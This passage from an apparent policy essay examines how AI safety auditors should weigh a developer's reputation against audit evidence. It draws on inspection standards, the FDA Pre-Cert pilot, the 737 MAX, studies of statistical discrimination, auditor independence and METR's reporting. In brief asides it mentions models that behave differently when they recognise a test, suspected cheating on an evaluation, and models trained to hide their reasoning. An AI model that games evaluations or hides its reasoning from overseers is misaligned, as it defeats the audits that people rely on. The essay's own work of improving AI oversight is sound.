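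An AI auditor who made this mistake would count the developer's record twice, once in the prior and again when scoring the evidence. Suppose a developer's good record leads an auditor reading transcripts to score its model 5 points too high. In the earlier example, this raises the final estimate by 1.4 points with the noisy audit and by 3 points with the more precise one, whose score gets more weight. Blind review of the results would help prevent this error.

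The accounting record in this experiment came from other investments, and a follow-up using a record of inventory estimates gave similar results. AI auditors may be just as likely to let a developer's good results in one area, such as refusing harmful requests, make them view evidence about another area, such as deception, more favorably.

### Switching rules in factories

Factory inspectors turned the use of past performance into explicit rules. A buyer who receives goods in large batches, called lots, can inspect a random sample from each one and reject the whole lot if the sample contains too many defects. The US standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, which grew out of a military standard, has three levels of inspection and says when to move between them:

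| Current level | What happens | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail | Tightened |
| Normal | Ten lots in a row pass, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees | Reduced |
| Tightened | Five lots in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five lots fail in total | Inspection stops until the supplier improves |
| Reduced | A lot fails or comes close to failing, or production becomes irregular | Normal |

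When items come in lots of 2,000 and the target is no more than 1 percent defective, normal inspection at the usual level of thoroughness samples 125 items and allows three defects. Tightened inspection samples the same number but allows only two defects. Reduced inspection samples 50 items.

The rules work because a supplier with a bad process will almost never earn the lighter inspection. If 1 percent of the items are defective, each lot has a 96 percent chance of passing normal inspection, and the chance of ten passes in a row is 68 percent. If 3 percent are defective, those chances fall to 48 percent and less than one in a thousand.

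Reduced inspection is a weak test. If a trusted supplier's defect rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, the standard's usual sampling tables will still accept about 94 percent of its lots. But two or more defects in the sample of 50 bring back normal inspection for the next lot, and each lot at the higher rate has about a 44 percent chance of producing that many. The supplier will therefore typically return to normal inspection within two or three lots. The inspector can rely on a weak test because it soon exposes a decline, and a few poor lots in the meantime do limited harm.

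Inspectors still check lots from trusted suppliers. Under a related scheme called skip-lot sampling, they let some lots from a supplier with an excellent record through unchecked, but continue to test a fraction of that supplier's lots.

Very little of this carries over to major AI releases. A production line can turn out ten lots in a week using the same machines and design, but one developer might take several years to produce ten comparable frontier models. The requirement for steady production would disqualify a developer that kept changing its methods. One bad release could also do far more harm than a crate of faulty bolts, and a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

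The rules would better suit frequent small updates to a single model. An auditor could run a short test on each update, return to the full test after one bad result, and treat any major change as a new production line.

### The FDA's attempt to certify developers first

Medical software is a closer comparison, because developers update it often and its safety depends partly on how those developers work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical devices one product at a time. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could assess a company first and then give its products a shorter review. The plan also included monitoring the products' performance in use.

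The first step was an "excellence appraisal". FDA (2019) describes visits of three or four days by a team with experts in software, clinical care, product review, compliance and business operations. The team talked to the people who built and maintained selected products, and asked for evidence that the company's processes worked. The FDA eventually identified 250 performance measures in nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returning to an earlier version after a bad update). *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) reports that the agency learned more from these measures than from the company's written procedures alone. The most mature companies could cite specific cases in which their own data had led them to improve a product.

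The FDA first tested the idea on products it had already reviewed. It wrote a mock appraisal summary, cut down the original applications and asked experienced reviewers whether they could reach a decision. They generally said they could, and in 2019 the agency considered the approach feasible. But the test didn't show that their decisions would be right. By 2022 the FDA was less satisfied with the summaries and had concluded that reviewers needed either a simple statement that the company was certified or a detailed report, because anything in between raised more questions than it answered.

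The next stage was to try the method on new products alongside the ordinary review. The FDA could formally use it only for novel devices that went through a particular legal route, and it found few suitable products. Only nine companies were taking part, and US law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more people or organisations.

Another problem with the legal route was that any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency couldn't require participants to supply extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results weren't specific enough for regulatory decisions. In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was impractical without new legislation.

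So the pilot ended mainly for legal and practical reasons, and it was too small to show whether companies with good appraisals make safer software. The FDA did find that information about a company's development processes could be useful across many of its products, but that an appraisal couldn't replace a product's own clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for risky or novel devices. The agency wasn't yet ready to say even which low-risk devices could go without a review.

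In *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, Lenz (2022) concludes that the FDA may have confirmed that it needs to review moderate-risk products even when a company goes well beyond ordinary manufacturing standards. Lenz, an expert at a law firm that advises device makers, also points out that a detailed appraisal report might be as much work as the documents it was meant to replace.

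Some of the conditions that made the appraisals informative also hold for AI developers. They can collect data on how their products are used, release fixes quickly, and count complaints and rollbacks. These data are much more informative about common failures than about rare catastrophes. An AI auditor could divide the work as the FDA suggested, examining a developer's security, monitoring and incident reporting once for several models, but testing each new model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards separately. A good appraisal would then shorten the audit without replacing the model-specific tests, which are the most likely to reveal a new danger.

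### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators let trusted manufacturers do some of the inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain employees of companies such as Boeing to check on its behalf that designs meet safety rules. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this programme while it was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

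The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as a new version of the 737, which had entered service almost fifty years earlier. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS, new flight-control software that relied on one sensor at a time, to push the nose down repeatedly.

A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, new software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to independently assess whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that important FAA certification engineers didn't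 know about the change.

A committee of the US House of Representatives was harsher in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

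A better response to the first crash might have prevented the second. The FAA told pilots how to handle the fault and then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The inquiries don't establish that Boeing's reputation caused this decision. But by then the regulator had direct evidence about the new aircraft, and the long record of older 737s provided very little evidence about MCAS.

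Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. This defence of delegation is reasonable for familiar designs, because commercial aircraft make millions of flights a year and independent investigators examine the serious accidents. A manufacturer's record on an established component is therefore very informative.

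AI developers also have large numbers of users, but a much weaker system for learning from failures. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it to, whereas accident investigators don't need the manufacturer's invitation. AI developers also present many new models as successors to earlier ones, and the MAX shows how people can miss the one change that matters when a product keeps a familiar name. The European exemption for models similar to a safe reference model has the same weakness.

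In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets a manufacturer's staff approve the safety of a critical system. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. A developer with a good record could approve routine updates itself but would need an outsider to check any new safeguard and the assumptions about how people will use or attack it.

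## When trust in a developer is misplaced

An auditor can correctly apply the formula for weighing a developer's record against an audit and still get a wrong estimate, because the formula uses the auditor's opinion of the developer, which may be wrong. An auditor with the right opinion can still misread the evidence, or read it correctly and soften the report.

### False beliefs about groups

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) is about discrimination that stems from incorrect beliefs about groups. An employer who discriminates in this way may not dislike any group and may reason correctly from each applicant's test score, but starts from mistaken beliefs about group averages. Economists have mostly ignored this possibility. Of 105 papers that tested for discrimination in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, 62 percent discussed whether preferences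 or beliefs were the cause, but fewer than 7 percent examined whether the beliefs were accurate.

To see how much this matters, Bohren and colleagues had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 worker profiles that listed country, sex, age and trivia such as a favourite film, but not the worker's score. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, knowing that a hired worker would earn them one cent per correct answer. Later they estimated how well each group had done.

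| Average gap | Americans compared with Indians | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered (cents) | 2.14 lower | 1.05 higher |
| Correct answers | 0.65 higher | 3.32 higher |
| Correct answers employers expected | 2.72 lower | 1.89 higher |

Employers offered Americans less than Indians because they thought Indians would score higher, though Americans actually did slightly better. Anyone who saw only the wages and the scores would conclude that the employers disliked Americans. When Bohren and colleagues told employers the true averages and showed them ten more profiles, the premium for Indian workers fell by half. The correct information made offers more accurate, but it also widened the gap between men and women from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated the difference in their scores.

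These employers had no test result for any individual, so their beliefs about groups affected their decisions more than an AI auditor's beliefs about a developer should. But an auditor may have fewer chances to discover that its beliefs are wrong. Bohren and colleagues point out that wrong beliefs can last when evaluators get little feedback. An auditor who always blocks a distrusted developer's models never learns how they would have behaved after release. The auditor does see how a trusted developer's models behave after release, but a rare and serious flaw may not show up for years.

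If an auditor favours one developer, outsiders can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the auditor likes the company, trusts it for good reasons or trusts it mistakenly. Bohren and colleagues address this by asking evaluators what they believe and comparing the answers with the facts. An auditing group could do this with little effort by having its staff predict each model's score on every test beforehand. If their predictions were consistently too high for one company, that would show they overrate it, though this method wouldn't detect a flaw that the tests miss.

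### What better evidence does to a wrong belief

A more precise audit reduces the damage from a false belief, as in the earlier example of an inflated reputation. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in a general model of wages. Suppose productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and the rest 0. Employers believe that three quarters of a group are productive, but only a quarter are. If employers know nothing about individuals, competition makes them pay every member of the group 0.75. If they can identify the productive workers perfectly, they pay those workers 1 and the others nothing, so the group's average pay falls to 0.25.

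Better information also helps employers match workers to suitable jobs, which never lowers a group's average pay. Under fairly mild conditions, a group that employers underrate therefore gains from better information, while an overrated group can gain or lose.

Escudé and colleagues prove that better information narrows the gap between equally good groups only under strict conditions, and that it can widen the gap when it changes employers' decisions. The same can happen with audits. Suppose 10 percent of each of two developers' models are unsafe, but the auditor thinks the figure is 3 percent for one developer and 30 percent for the other. As before, an unsafe release is 20 times as harmful as a needless delay, so the auditor releases a model only if its probability of being unsafe is below 4.8 percent.

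| Audit | Trusted developer's models released | Distrusted developer's models released | Trusted developer's models that are unsafe and released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Weaker (60% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | 67% | 0% | 4% |
| Better (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 83% | 0% | 2% |
| Excellent (95% for both) | 86% | 86% | 0.5% |

Replacing the weaker audit with the better one widens the gap from 67 points to 83. Fewer of the trusted developer's safe models fail by mistake, but the auditor still puts the distrusted developer's models at almost 9 percent after a pass, so they stay blocked. Only the excellent audit overcomes the auditor's prejudice. Each improvement still makes the public safer, even when it doesn't help the distrusted developer, because fewer unsafe models get through on an undeserved reputation.

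### Seeing what the label suggests

People with correct beliefs about a group can still read the evidence unfairly. In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) recruited 241 Americans to judge fictitious people, each of whom belonged to a green or an orange group and had a value between 0 and 100. The green group averaged 40 and the orange group 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. In the main version, both distributions stayed on the screen so that nobody had to guess or remember them.

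In that version, participants learned which group a person belonged to and then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots was the person's value. Participants guessed the value and then saw the right answer, and did this 75 times. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $20.

Even in the second half of the session, guesses were on average 1.8 points too high for orange people and 1.7 points too low for green people. Giving weight to the group average can't explain this, because it raises guesses for people below their group's average and lowers them for people above it, so the group's average guess should still be right. The bias disappeared among participants who judged only one group, and with practice it mostly disappeared among those who saw the dots before learning the group. Esponda and colleagues conclude that the label changed how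 people perceived the dots.

The same participants gave the group averages too little weight, 16 to 20 percent, when they saw the dots imprecisely enough to justify 43 to 45 percent. This mistake and their misperception of the dots largely offset each other. On the published estimates, an orange person got a guess about 7 points higher than a green person with the same value, and roughly half of that gap came from misperceiving the dots. A perfectly rational judge would have produced a gap of almost 9 points. An auditor's overall treatment of two developers could similarly look reasonable even if the auditor read one company's transcripts too favorably and gave both companies' records too little weight.

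A bias of less than 2 points is small compared with a 20-point difference between groups, and guessing dots is very different from expert work. But the financial auditors made a similar mistake in their own field, rating a poor comparison more highly when it came from a trusted client.

### Auditors who depend on the company

More evidence would correct a false belief, but it doesn't help when an auditor knows the truth and has a reason not to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court ordered in 1996 that factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) talked to regulators, auditors and factories, who all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Factories reported paying about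 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently often skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

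- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm with itself, so it was not caused by the new system attracting more honest or competent firms. Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the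 dirtiest plants improved the most.

The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because the plants got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce each other. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. If factories choose their auditors, even a closely checked auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

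An AI regulator could copy most of this system, including the repeat tests. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same model with the same software. That would catch careless or dishonest work, but the second team would get the same wrong answer if the model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test.

Some American plans look more like Gujarat's old system. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for licensed private organisations to certify AI developers, with each developer typically choosing and paying its own certifier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. The article instead proposes compulsory liability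 insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. This should work best for ordinary harms, because an insurer has much less reason to estimate the probability accurately for a catastrophe that costs far more than the policy covers.

### METR on its own relationships

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it needs them to give it access. METR says the companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

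In its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR was unusually open about the effects of this dependence. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. Any of the companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

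METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike under some earlier arrangements. METR also gained nothing by admitting to these practices, which is some evidence of its honesty. But the practices could still make a report too favourable, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose there are ten weak clues about a company, five good and five bad, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its direction, so that together they cancel out. If the evaluator leaves out two of the bad ones because they are hard to defend, the remaining eight favour the company by 2.25 to 1. METR didn't say whether it was equally strict with weak claims that favoured a company.

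Letting companies withdraw silently creates a similar problem, since a company with alarming results has the most reason to do so. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't know whether a fifth began the process and withdrew. The report also avoids comparing companies, so a reader who wants to know which one is safer gets little help from it and will probably fall back on reputation.

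Some outside groups are less dependent on developers. Buck says that Redwood mostly doesn't rely on official relationships with them and that losing those relationships would be unfortunate but wouldn't threaten its existence. A group in that position can be blunt, but it may have much less inside information.

### Counting a reputation twice

Even an honest auditor with accurate beliefs can mislead readers by combining the developer's reputation with the test result and publishing only the conclusion. Readers who have their own opinion of the developer will then adjust the conclusion to reflect it, counting the developer's reputation twice.

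Suppose 20 percent of all models are unsafe, so the odds that a model is unsafe are 0.25. A trusted developer's reputation divides these odds by 5, and a distrusted developer's multiplies them by 5. In the weaker audit from earlier, a fail doubles the odds and a pass multiplies them by 0.57. If the trusted developer's model fails, the odds are 0.25 ÷ 5 × 2 = 0.1, a probability of 9.1 percent. A reader who trusts the developer and mistakes this for the result of the audit alone will divide by 5 again and get odds of 0.02, counting the developer's reputation twice.

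| Developer and result | Probability unsafe, reputation counted once | Probability unsafe, reputation counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, pass | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Trusted, fail | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Distrusted, pass | 42% | 78% |
| Distrusted, fail | 71% | 93% |

With a limit of 4.8 percent, the auditor would block the trusted developer's failed model and the reader would release it. The reader's error is worse if the trusted developer is actually no better than average. The correct odds after a fail are then 0.5, so the auditor's figure is 5 times too low and the reader's is 25 times too low.

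The same evidence can also be counted again as trust passes from one party to another. A journalist may trust a company because a regulator does, and the regulator may trust it because an auditor does, although all three are relying on the same few facts. Bohren and colleagues cite theoretical work in which one evaluator's false beliefs spread to others who learn from that evaluator's decisions.

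### Reporting the test separately

The simplest remedy for double counting is to publish what the test showed separately from what the auditor concludes. In the example, the auditor would report that the fail doubles the odds, and readers could apply that to whatever they already believed. Publishing the odds before and after the audit would also work, since dividing 0.1 by 0.05 gives the same factor of 2. For a score out of 100, the auditor would publish the raw score and its likely error alongside the final estimate.

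Reporting test results separately from the auditor's opinion of the developer also makes favouritism easier to spot. If an auditor gave two developers very different verdicts after similar test results, readers could see that the difference came from the auditor's opinion of the companies and ask for the reasons.

Separating evidence from trust in the developer is harder when the evidence is secret. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", not as a criticism, for a report whose conclusion relies on facts it doesn't state. Readers of such a report can't tell how much of the conclusion comes from private test results and how much from the auditor's trust in the developer. The auditor could at least say how much the private evidence raised or lowered its estimate, which would rarely reveal a trade secret.

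Buck also distinguishes generating facts from analysing them, and suspects the two need quite different skills. For example, the specialists who try to break into a company's systems needn't belong to the organisation that makes the overall assessment. Dividing the work this way would produce a test result before anyone added a verdict to it.

Developer assurances can't be separated from the developer's reputation, but an auditor can list which findings depend on those assurances. Readers who distrust the company can then discount those findings and keep the others.

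### Graders who don't know the developer

Hiding the developer's name should stop its reputation from affecting how people score the evidence. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with a finance manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. They sent reviewers the same manuscript but varied which author's name appeared, if any. When reviewers saw only Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when they saw no name and 65 percent when they saw only Inoua's.

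Huber and colleagues call this status bias and regard hiding authors' names as a minimum requirement for unbiased review. The effect is large, given that every reviewer could read the full paper. But a reviewer who can't check every step has some reason to expect better work from a Nobel laureate, and the experiment doesn't show how much difference the name should have made. Status may also matter less in everyday reviewing than in a comparison between a laureate and an unknown. The University of Vermont reports that authors from top-ranked universities who submitted to top science journals were accepted only slightly more often than others, though such data can't separate the effect of a university's reputation from that of its papers' quality.

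Blinding also discards information. In one version of the dots experiment, participants never learned which group a person belonged to. They treated the groups equally, and Esponda and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. But by their estimates, the average squared error was about 20 percent higher than in the main version, though the difference could be due to chance. For a perfectly rational judge with the same eyesight, blinding would have raised the error more, by about 28 percent, because that judge would have made better use of the group averages when they applied.

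Most of the bias disappeared when participants saw the dots before the label, and they were at least as accurate as those who saw the label first. An auditing group could follow the same order by having graders score the evidence without seeing the developer's name, recording the scores, and only then combining them with the track record.

Blind grading would suit any task in which people judge what a model did. Graders could read transcripts from several companies' models in random order, with the names replaced. Deciding how to treat suspected cheating would be a good use of this method, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that decision. The auditing group should also ask graders to guess the developer, and check whether those who guessed correctly scored the model differently.

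Much of an AI audit can't be blind. Evaluators know which company they are auditing if they work in its offices, read its incident reports, examine its security or set up the model with its help. Even a transcript can be hard to interpret without facts about the developer, such as whether it trained the model to hide its reasoning. The auditor can share such facts without naming the developer, but there are so few frontier developers that the facts may identify it.

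Blind grading does little about auditors' dependence on the developer either, because the people who negotiate access with a company usually also help decide what the report includes, and they always know which company it is about.

### Assuming the worst about what is undisclosed

Reputation has the most influence when a developer discloses nothing, because the auditor has to guess. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe if the developer monitors all of its internal use and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, and the developer won't say which. An auditor who is 90 percent sure that a trusted company monitors everything would estimate the risk at 1.9 percent. If the same auditor were only 40 percent sure about a distrusted company, the estimate would be 6.4 percent. If the maximum risk allowed for release were 4.8 percent, the auditor would release the first model and block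 the second, although neither company had provided any evidence.

Assuming the worst gives both models a risk of 10 percent and blocks both, so a developer's reputation can't help it, whether or not that reputation is deserved. If the auditor was right about the trusted company, blocking its model has an expected loss of 0.98, where 1 is the loss from delaying a safe model, compared with 0.38 for releasing it. If the trusted company was no more likely to monitor everything than the distrusted one, releasing its model has an expected loss of 1.28, compared with 0.94 for blocking it.

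A worst-case figure also poorly reflects what the auditor believes, which was the problem with AI Lab Watch's security rating for Google. Buck thinks persuading people to accept worst-case assessments may be hard but is probably worth trying.

The auditor can publish both the best guess and the worst case, which are 1.9 and 10 percent for the trusted company. Because the limit lies between them, readers can see that the release depends entirely on trusting the company about its monitoring, and that the auditor should insist on an answer before approving the model. If the limit were 15 percent, the missing answer wouldn't affect the decision, and the company could keep it private.

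If an auditor is to assume the worst about what a developer withholds, it has to list the specific questions the developer declined to answer. Every developer leaves countless things undisclosed, and an auditor who assumed the worst about all of them would never approve anything. Readers also need to know that the developer took part. If it can withdraw silently, as companies could in METR's pilot, readers won't know that it withheld anything.

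## How developers respond when reputation counts

Developers choose how much safety work to do, and relying heavily on their records shrinks the immediate reward for that work. The case for letting a developer's record outweigh an audit assumes that the developer won't exploit that reliance.

In the earlier example, a 10-point change in a model's true safety moves the auditor's estimate by 2.8 points with the noisier audit and 6.1 with the more precise one. Suppose the cost of each extra point of safety is proportional to the number of points the developer has already added. A developer that cares only about the estimate would then add 28 percent as many points under the noisier audit as under a perfect one.

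Developers have reasons besides reputation to make their models safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a company that sells access to its model to competing businesses. These businesses bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. The seller therefore profits from safety even if accidents never hurt its own reputation, but it may still invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, whose victims may have no dealings with the company. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies can't charge extra for safety work because buyers can't tell which companies have done it, and that independent certification could show them. A certificate that mostly reflected a company's old reputation would be a poor signal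 of that work.

### Incentives around a cut-off

The reward for safety work also depends on how close the developer is to the cut-off for release. Suppose the auditor approves models with an estimated safety of at least 65 and uses the noisier audit, whose scores are typically off by 12 points:

| Safety predicted by the record | Audit score needed | Chance of approval if true safety is 60 | Chance of approval if true safety is 80 |
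|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 26 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 78 | 7% | 57% |
| 30 | 155 (impossible) | 0% | 0% |

The developer with the best record could let its model's safety fall from 80 to 60, which is below the cut-off, and still be almost certain of approval. The developer with the middling record has a strong reason to improve. The one with the worst record can't get approval whatever it does. Distrust can therefore encourage safety work, but only if it is moderate enough that the work could still lead to approval.

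*Delegation Rights* (2026) studies the certification of AI agents when the certifier measures their risk with some error. Investing in safety raises an agent's chance of passing, but some unsafe agents pass too, so the paper calls for monitoring, liability and suspension rules after certification. These later penalties matter most for trusted developers, because the audit barely constrains them.

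### Beliefs that make themselves true

An auditor's distrust can also cause the conduct the auditor expects. Arrow's model of hiring works this way, and Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed a version that resembles a release decision. Arrow's employers pay distrusted workers less for the same job, whereas Coate and Loury's employers decide whether to give a worker the better job at all. Applied to auditing, their model has three steps:

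1. The developer learns what the safety work on its next model would cost and decides whether to do it. The model is safe only if the developer does the work.
2. The auditor tests the model but can't see whether the developer did the work.
3. The auditor approves or blocks the model, based on the test result and a belief about how often this developer does the work.

How strict the auditor is depends on how often it believes the developer does the work, and how often the developer does the work depends on how strict it expects the auditor to be. In equilibrium, the auditor's belief is correct.

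Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that has three possible results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose safe models pass half the time and otherwise get an unclear result, while unsafe models fail 90 percent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Approval is worth $100 million to a developer, and the cost of the safety work varies evenly from zero to $100 million. The limit for release is again a 4.8 percent probability that the model is unsafe. Two developers with identical costs can then end up in very different positions:

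| | Trusted developer | Distrusted developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's response to an unclear result | Approve | Block |
| Chance of approval with the safety work | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of approval without it | 10% | 0% |
| Expected gain from doing the work | $90 million | $50 million |
| Share of models on which the developer does the work | 90% | 50% |
| Probability that a model with an unclear result is unsafe | 2.2% | 16.7% |

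The auditor is right about both developers, but the second would behave exactly like the first if the auditor treated it the same way, so it isn't naturally careless. Coate and Loury show that both sides do better when the evaluator is more trusting. Here the trusted developer earns an average of $50.5 million per model after paying for safety work, compared with $12.5 million for the distrusted one. The auditor also approves far more safe models from the trusted developer.

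In this example, the strict auditor blocks every unsafe model, so distrust doesn't cause more unsafe releases. But half of the distrusted developer's models are unsafe, which matters if the developer uses them internally.

A modest drop in trust can change how both the auditor and the developer behave. The auditor approves unclear results only if it believes the developer does the safety work on at least 80 percent of its models. If a scandal lowered that belief from 90 percent to 79, the auditor would stop approving unclear results, and a developer that expected this to last would do the safety work on only 50 percent of its models.

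A developer judged on its own record can escape a bad reputation by doing the safety work on several models in a row and letting the auditor see the results. Coate and Loury's workers can't do this, because no single worker can change what employers think of a whole group. Escape is also much harder for a developer when auditors judge it by its country or some other broad category, because one company's good conduct hardly changes the category's average.

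### Breaking the pattern

The simplest remedy is to treat equal test results equally, which gives both developers the same reason to do the work. Coate and Loury rule this out for hiring because a regulator would need to see everything the employer saw. An AI regulator could come closer to enforcing it if auditors recorded test results separately from their verdicts.

In Coate and Loury's model, one employer can't break the pattern alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. But they note that an employer could test its beliefs about its own staff by trying different standards. AI auditing is closer to this second case because there are few auditors and the same developers return. An auditor could tell a distrusted developer that it will approve the developer's next model even if the audit result is unclear. The auditor has to say this before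 the developer decides how much safety work to do, because if the developer has already built the model expecting strict treatment, an unclear result still means a 16.7 percent chance that the model is unsafe.

A better test can also remove the difference. If safe models got unclear results only 20 percent of the time, the auditor would be strict with both developers, and both would do the work on 80 percent of their models. The trusted developer would do a little less than before and the distrusted one much more.

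Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, points out that a bond can eliminate the discriminatory outcomes in these models. The worker puts up money and loses it if they turn out to be unqualified. With a large enough bond, a developer that had skipped the safety work would not want approval. A bond only works for failures that are discovered and that the developer can afford to pay for, so it would do little about a catastrophe.

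Approving more of a distrusted developer's models without changing the auditor's beliefs can lead the developer to do less safety work. Coate and Loury study a rule that forces employers to promote both groups at the same rate. Employers who still distrust one group may comply by promoting some of its members who fail the test, which reduces the reward for becoming qualified. In the example, the auditor approves 91 percent of the trusted developer's models. To match that rate, the auditor might approve 89 percent of the distrusted developer's failed models, and the developer would then do the safety work on only 10 percent of its models, down from 50 percent. This happens only if distrusted developers submit less than about 3 percent of all models. Otherwise, the auditor would do less harm by blocking some of the trusted developer's unclear models.

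People may also respond better than the theory predicts. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome in the laboratory, but where the model predicted the bad outcome, participants invested more than predicted.

Trusted developers may resist any of these remedies. In Coate and Loury's model, one group's success does not harm the other. In *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, Moro and Norman (2004) assume instead that the groups compete in the same labour market, and they find that the favoured group always gains from discrimination against the other. AI developers compete for the same customers, so an established company has a financial reason to oppose reforms that would help a distrusted rival.

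### How a record rewards effort

Relying on records also gives developers a reason to build good ones. Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns describes this motive in managers. Nobody knows a manager's ability, including the manager, and each year's results depend on ability, effort and luck. Employers pay managers what they expect them to produce, so a manager works hard now to look more able later. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when judging ability, so slacking would make the manager look less able than they are. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmström's mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

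The incentive is strongest when employers know little about the manager, and it weakens as the record settles. The same happens to a developer in the earlier example. Suppose it makes one model 10 points safer than it otherwise would have, and the auditor uses the noisier audit:

| Release | Average rise in the estimate for this model | Average rise in the estimate of the developer's average afterwards |
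|---|---|---|
| First | 4.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Fifth | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Thirteenth | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |

Both rewards shrink together, so career concerns don't make up for the weak immediate incentive of a developer with a long record.

An auditor can prevent much of this decline by giving old releases less weight. In Holmström's model, effort can continue if ability keeps changing, because employers never finish learning about it. If a developer's average safety typically drifts by 5 points between releases, as in an earlier example, a 10-point improvement raises the estimate of that average by about 3.9 points even after a very long record. Discounting old evidence thus makes the prior more accurate and preserves the developer's incentive to work on safety.

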